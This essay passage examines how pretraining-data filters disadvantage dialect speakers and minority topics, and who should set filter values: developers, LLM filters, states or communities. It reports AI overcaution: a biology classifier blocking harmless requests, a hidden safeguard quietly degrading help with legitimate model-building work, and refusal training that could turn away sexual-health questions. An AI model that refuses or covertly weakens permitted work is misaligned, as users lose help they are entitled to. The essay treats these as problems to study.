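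All the methods that changed the model's predictions damaged them more on African American English and on tweets that mentioned minorities than on white-aligned English. One method made the model 2.1 times as uncertain about the next token in white-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as uncertain in tweets that mentioned minorities. Another widened the gap between African American English and white-aligned English from a factor of about three to almost 400 at its strongest setting, which would make a model useless for anyone writing in African American English.

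Crowdworkers also preferred the original model's continuations more often when the prompt was in African American English. The detoxified models tended to change the subject. These results show that biased toxicity labels can make a model worse at handling a dialect, but adjusting a finished model can do much more harm than leaving some pages out of its training data.

### Reweighting what remains

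A developer can correct some of the imbalance without putting the harmful material back. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this for an image generator. The company had filtered out violent and sexual images, with a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. This removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule.

The filter also removed more images of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered images mostly produced men, while one trained on the filtered images produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original images more often showed women in sexualised contexts, and that the classifier may have been biased.

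The correction gives more weight to the kinds of image that the filter removed too often:

1. OpenAI drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability *P* that an image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. It gave each image in the filtered dataset a weight of *P* / (1 − *P*). An image with *P* = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.
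4. During training, it multiplied the loss on each image by its weight, which has much the same effect as showing the model that image more often.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining images are cats. A classifier that can only tell the two animals apart will give a dog *P* = 0.6 and a cat *P* = 0.43, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

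This works only if the classifier is weak. A classifier that learned exactly which images the filter removes could not distinguish between the images that survived, so it would give them all the same weight. OpenAI wanted it to pick up broad categories, such as pictures of women, without learning the filter's precise rule.

After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and its output on the biased examples became much more like the unfiltered model's. This is good evidence that the filter had caused the extra bias. Reweighting doesn't correct bias that existed before filtering, so the model would probably still show mostly male chief executives.

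OpenAI made the filters less strict for its next image generator, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

Developers could reweight text in the same way, but only the text that the filter keeps. If a word list removes every page containing a reclaimed slur, giving more weight to other pages in the dialect will help the model learn the dialect's grammar but not how speakers use that word. The model might also memorise the remaining pages because there are so few of them.

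### From the model to the user

Counts of removed pages show directly that harm filters remove more text from some groups than from others. Welbl's experiment shows that such a filter can make a base model worse at predicting those groups' language, at least with strict thresholds and a fairly small model. It is an inference that people then get worse service from a finished assistant. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance "a direct consequence" of removing the text, but they trained no models to test this. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) claims only that filtering can limit a model's ability to understand or write minority dialects.

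There is good evidence that finished models treat dialects differently. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models judged people who used African American English more negatively. According to the summary of this research in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the same models described African Americans fairly positively when someone mentioned their race explicitly. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback.

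But Hofmann's study did not compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, so it can't show that filters cause this prejudice. The models could have learned it from web pages that no harm filter would flag, or post-training could have taught them to avoid openly racist statements without changing their underlying associations. *Dialect vs Demographics* also points to reward models, which tend to prefer mainstream English and could teach an assistant the same preference.

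The prejudice is also distinct from a lack of knowledge. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on text in the dialect, and all six preferred to continue it in standard English, for example with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". Steering the models' internal activity changed this preference more than prompting or a light form of fine-tuning did. This suggests the models had probably learned something about the dialect in pretraining but tended not to use it. Restoring the missing pages would help a model that can't understand its users, but might do little for one that understands them and still replies in standard English.

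It is also unclear whether an assistant should always reply in the user's dialect. Earlier research cited in the same work found that Black users are hurt when a model corrects their English, but want to choose when the model uses African American English.

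## Who should choose the values in a filter

Somebody has to write a filter's word list, label its examples or set its threshold. Developers do much of this now, though language models increasingly make the individual judgements. Governments have begun to set rules, and some critics want the affected communities to have a say.

A clinic in a Black neighbourhood of a US city might publish advice for young men on condoms and testing, written in African American English and using its readers' own words for body parts and sex acts. C4's word list would almost certainly remove the page. A model could still learn how infections spread from thousands of other health sites, but it would lose an example of someone discussing sex frankly and without contempt in that dialect. The loss would therefore affect the model's propensities more than its knowledge.

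### Developers

Developers have a good claim to choose a filter's values because they are held responsible for the product. If a model insults a customer or helps someone make a weapon, the company that built it faces the lawsuits and lost business. The company can also train test models to see what a filter does, which few outsiders can afford.

Outsiders can hold a company to account only for choices they know about. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data. None had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

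The 2026 documents show little improvement. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data". Yet the card's section on data and training has only one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. In the card for the older GPT-4o, OpenAI named its moderation tools and some of their targets, including hateful content, violence and information about weapons of mass destruction. It also argued that most effective safety work happens after pretraining. OpenAI now explains its filtering choices less, even though crediting pretraining data with some of the alignment gives it more reason to explain them. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes its cleaning and filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification".

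Companies have a commercial reason and a security reason for this silence. If data has improved efficiency more than model design has, as Patel and Han found, a good filtering recipe is worth hiding from competitors. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but held back the pretraining text they had filtered, since a ready-made collection of sensitive biology could help an attacker. Neither reason justifies much secrecy about how a company treats slang or sex education. Held and the rest of the Marin team have shown that fuller disclosure is possible by publishing their list of sources, their processing code and the results of their proxy runs.

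A developer might want to keep the clinic's page, especially if it plans to sell a health assistant. But an obscene reply can make the news, while hardly anyone will notice a missing page, and the clinic would never find out. A cautious company therefore has more reason to remove the page than to keep it.

### Language models

Developers now hand many of these judgements to language models. For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 labelled examples. The labels came from GPT-4 according to their abstract, and from GPT-4o-mini according to a later section. A third passage calls the examples "expert-annotated", so it is unclear how much human experts contributed. The team held back some of the model's labels as the ground truth for comparing classifiers, so a classifier did well if it agreed with an OpenAI model, whether or not a person would have agreed. Qwen,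 a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then helped to score the web pages.

A language model used as a filter can take context into account, which a word list can't, and it spares people from reading abuse all day. With a written specification like the one Liang uses, a critic could propose a sentence to add, such as "keep health advice in any dialect, including advice that uses slang".

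No specification covers every page, so the large model fills the gaps with judgements it learned elsewhere. Small models then copy those judgements imperfectly. The 94.6% agreement that Liang reports measures how well a chain of three small classifiers imitates the large model, not how well either follows the specification. Across ten billion pages, a 5.4% disagreement rate would mean 540 million different decisions. Average agreement is also a poor measure of how the classifiers handle rare pages. If one page in 100,000 resembled the clinic's, the small classifiers could get every one of them wrong and agreement would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

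A model's mistakes matter more when many developers use it to filter data. Suppose five datasets each use a filter that wrongly rejects 20% of a certain kind of page. The chance that all five reject a given page of that kind is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the filters make their mistakes independently, but 20% if they all copy the same model. Real filters fall between these cases, but several trends are moving them towards the second. Maini and colleagues hope that their classifier will become a "de-facto standard" for later datasets. Liang has used the small classifiers to build a public dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, close to the amount Marin used to train its largest model.

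Rewriting data spreads a model's judgement further than filtering does, because the model also writes the text. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to clean datasets that contain private or otherwise undesirable material, in the hope of making it safer to train on the large amount of user-written text that isn't on the public web. *K2-Horizon* gives a language model eight retrieved documents and asks it to write a new text that demonstrates a chosen behaviour, such as explaining a concept to a novice. It warns that developers can easily miss repetitive patterns in trillions of synthetic tokens, and that the trained model may then reproduce them. One such pattern could be a moral attitude, which would be harder to spot than a stock phrase.

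SafeLM's pipeline would handle the clinic's page according to its safety score. If the score were middling, Meta's Llama model would rewrite the page under instructions to make each sentence safe when read alone. The rewrite would probably keep the medical facts but lose the dialect and bluntness. If the score were high, the page would become one of the refusal conversations. Because the team's list of harmful requests includes "sexual or adult content", a model trained on these conversations could learn to turn away the people the clinic was trying to reach.

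### States

Unlike a company or its language model, a legislature has a public mandate, and it can bind every developer in a market to rules that citizens can debate and courts can interpret. The main objection is that governments have their own interests in what people read, and one that controls the filters can influence every model in the country at once. China, the European Union and the United States have taken very different approaches.

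| Rule | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules and standards | Screening of sources and checks on the final data | Pretraining data, fine-tuning data and outputs |
| EU public summary of training content | Disclosure of the main sources and some processing steps | Data from all stages of training |
| US order on federal AI purchases | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Outputs of models the government buys |

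China goes furthest in regulating pretraining data. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They explicitly cover pretraining and require developers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. Under a technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, developers must assess a source before collecting data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information".

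The 5% is a limit for accepting a source, and developers must still filter what they collect. People then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass, and software inspects at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must pass. An item passes if it shows none of 31 listed risks, which range from discrimination and privacy violations to inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. National standards that built on this document took effect on 1 November 2025, including one specifically about data for pretraining and fine-tuning. The standards are formally voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them because they must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

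The 2024 document takes its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from a regulation on online content. The illegal categories include obscenity and threats to national unity, and the unhealthy ones include sexual innuendo and vulgarity. A reviewer could easily classify frank advice about sex as obscene or vulgar. Because the 5% limit applies to whole sources, a sexual-health site could then be excluded entirely, including its uncontroversial pages about vaccination or clinic hours, while the same advice might stay in the data if it appeared on a large general news site.

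The EU requires disclosure and leaves most choices about values to developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has obliged providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce this from August 2026. In one such summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl and pages its own crawler collected, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the data.

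The summary is much less informative about filtering. OpenAI describes its data as "filtered for quality and safety" without defining either word or saying how much it removed. For illegal content, it lists measures it "may" use, such as keyword rules and classifiers. The Commission's template calls for the names of the top 10% of scraped websites by size of content, but OpenAI describes only types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources.

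OpenAI gives more detail about copyright. Its crawler follows website owners' instructions not to use their pages for training, and the company uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. The clinic could therefore ask OpenAI to leave its page out, but it has no comparable way to ask OpenAI to keep the page, or to find out whether it did.

The US order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and evaluations.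 The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order to their contracts.

The order therefore affects pretraining only indirectly, when a vendor changes its data to get the required outputs. It would not require removing the clinic's page, which takes no political side. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A vendor that upsampled African American English to correct a biased filter might worry about how an agency would see that, even though the purpose was to make the model understand more of its users.

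### Communities and many traditions

People who speak a dialect are better able to judge whether a sentence in it is rude than annotators who don't, and they suffer most from a filter's mistakes. Sap and colleagues found that merely telling crowdworkers the likely dialect of tweets led them to rate the tweets as less offensive, so an audit that involves speakers of the dialect should catch errors that a general test misses.

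An audit of how a filter treats a dialect would collect pages in that dialect, have speakers label them using the developer's own definition of harm, and compare the filter's false-flag rate with its rate on other writing. Finding the pages is difficult. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the web, a random sample of 10,000 pages will contain about ten examples. Automated searches find more but make many mistakes, as Deas and colleagues discovered. Clinics, local newspapers and community groups could supply pages directly, though these might not be typical of the web.

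Developers could also use several filters that reflect different communities' standards. The result depends heavily on how they combine the filters' decisions. Suppose three filters each wrongly reject 20% of harmless pages and miss 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for keeping a page | Harmless pages lost | Harmful pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any one filter accepts it | 0.8% | 27.1% |
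| All three accept it | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The first rule resembles the way the K2 Team combined its quality classifiers. It suits filtering for swearing or sexual frankness, where keeping a few more bad pages does limited damage, but it would be reckless for instructions on making a pathogen, where even a small amount of text may matter.

Training a separate base model for each community would cost too much. A cheaper option is to keep one corpus and label each page with each community's judgment of it. This would extend the conditional training that Korbak and colleagues tested with one standard at a time. A health service could then ask the model for text that its patients would find acceptable. The labels could adapt the model's manner to different communities, but they wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge from any of them, since the model would have learned from all the pages.

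*Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous post from November 2026, proposes hiring scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard cases and to play the assistant in long recorded conversations. The post argues that companies already pay professionals to produce examples of office work, and that documents written by language models are less diverse than human writing. The proposal is mainly for fine-tuning and evaluation, but developers could also use the material in midtraining.

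The proposal is for at least two gigabytes of text, which is roughly 330 million English words or 450 million tokens. That is close to the 500 million tokens that Geodesic Research used when it added its stories about AI late in training. A thousand scholars, each finishing 1,000 words a day, would need about a year and a half to write that much. Recording conversations would be quicker, and a smaller collection might still be useful, but there would be strong pressure to let a language model write most of it.

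All these proposals require someone to decide who speaks for a community. A nurse and a church elder may both speak the dialect fluently and disagree completely about the clinic's page. If the advice is for gay men, a majority of local reviewers might vote to remove it, and gay men in that community would lose out again. Moral traditions also contradict one another, so even after collecting their views, somebody has to decide which ones the assistant should follow.

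Community reviewers have the stronger claim when the dispute is about what words mean. Speakers of the dialect can tell a developer that a word is ordinary and that the writer isn't insulting anyone. But fluency in the dialect gives nobody special authority to decide whether frank advice about sex belongs in the training data. Doctors, patients and parents also have an interest in that decision.

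### A minimum of disclosure

Outsiders need a way to check the result, whoever chooses the values. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a Data Safety Report Card, which gives the dataset's overall safety score and shows how often harmful text appears in each category of a standard list. The cards take little effort to produce and would let developers compare datasets before combining them.

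But a card of this kind records only the harmful content that remains in the dataset, so removing the clinic's page would improve the sexual-content figure. The card also inherits any bias in the classifier that produces the scores. If the classifier wrongly scores harmless writing in a dialect as harmful, a dataset could look safer the more of that writing its makers deleted.

A more useful card would cover the four questions that O'Brien and colleagues found unanswered. It would state the filter's definition of harm and the source of its labels, including the version of any language model involved. It would also report how much each filter removed and its error rates by subject and dialect, as judged by people who know those subjects and dialects. For dangerous knowledge, a developer could publish totals and broad categories and show the removed documents only to trusted reviewers. Error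 rates for dialects rarely need this protection.

### Whether pretraining choices are harder to contest

A user can see a refusal and complain about it, but someone whose page is filtered out of the training data usually gets no sign that this happened. A user whose dialect the model handles badly can't tell whether the cause is a filter, a reward model or a shortage of text in that dialect.

Companies can also change rules for a finished product quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests, because it was also blocking harmless ones. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier, and the rewriting took several weeks. The classifier runs alongside the model, so the model itself didn't need retraining. Changing behaviour through post-training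 takes more work, but still far less than repeating pretraining.

Rules for a finished product can also be hidden. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison's post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models, including their pretraining pipelines. Users had no way to notice it in use, but people could object to it because Anthropic had described it in its system card. Anthropic later replaced it with a safeguard that passes such requests to a different Claude model, as its other safeguards do.

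In open projects, pretraining may be easier to inspect than post-training. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that pretraining drew on a large public record, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, that people had built for other purposes. Post-training needs tasks more than documents, and no comparable shared collection of tasks exists. Anyone with enough storage can inspect what an open dataset's filter kept, and often compare it with the original crawl. Outsiders can't inspect either stage of a closed model, but they can test the finished assistant, which reflects the combined effect of both.

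Removing too much text from pretraining data is easier to correct than keeping too much. A developer who has removed too much can often add the missing text in midtraining, as Rathi and Radford did when they restored medical knowledge to a filtered model. If a developer has kept too much, later training tends to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. Developers therefore have a reason to filter broadly when they are worried about weapons, but hardly any reason to do so for the clinic's page, where keeping too much would do little harm.

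Even a mistake that is easy to correct may last if nobody outside the company can detect it. Once other developers have copied a public filtered dataset or used its labels to train their own classifiers, correcting the original does not correct the copies or the classifiers. The clinic would have to persuade each developer separately, and few of them would know that the page had ever existed.
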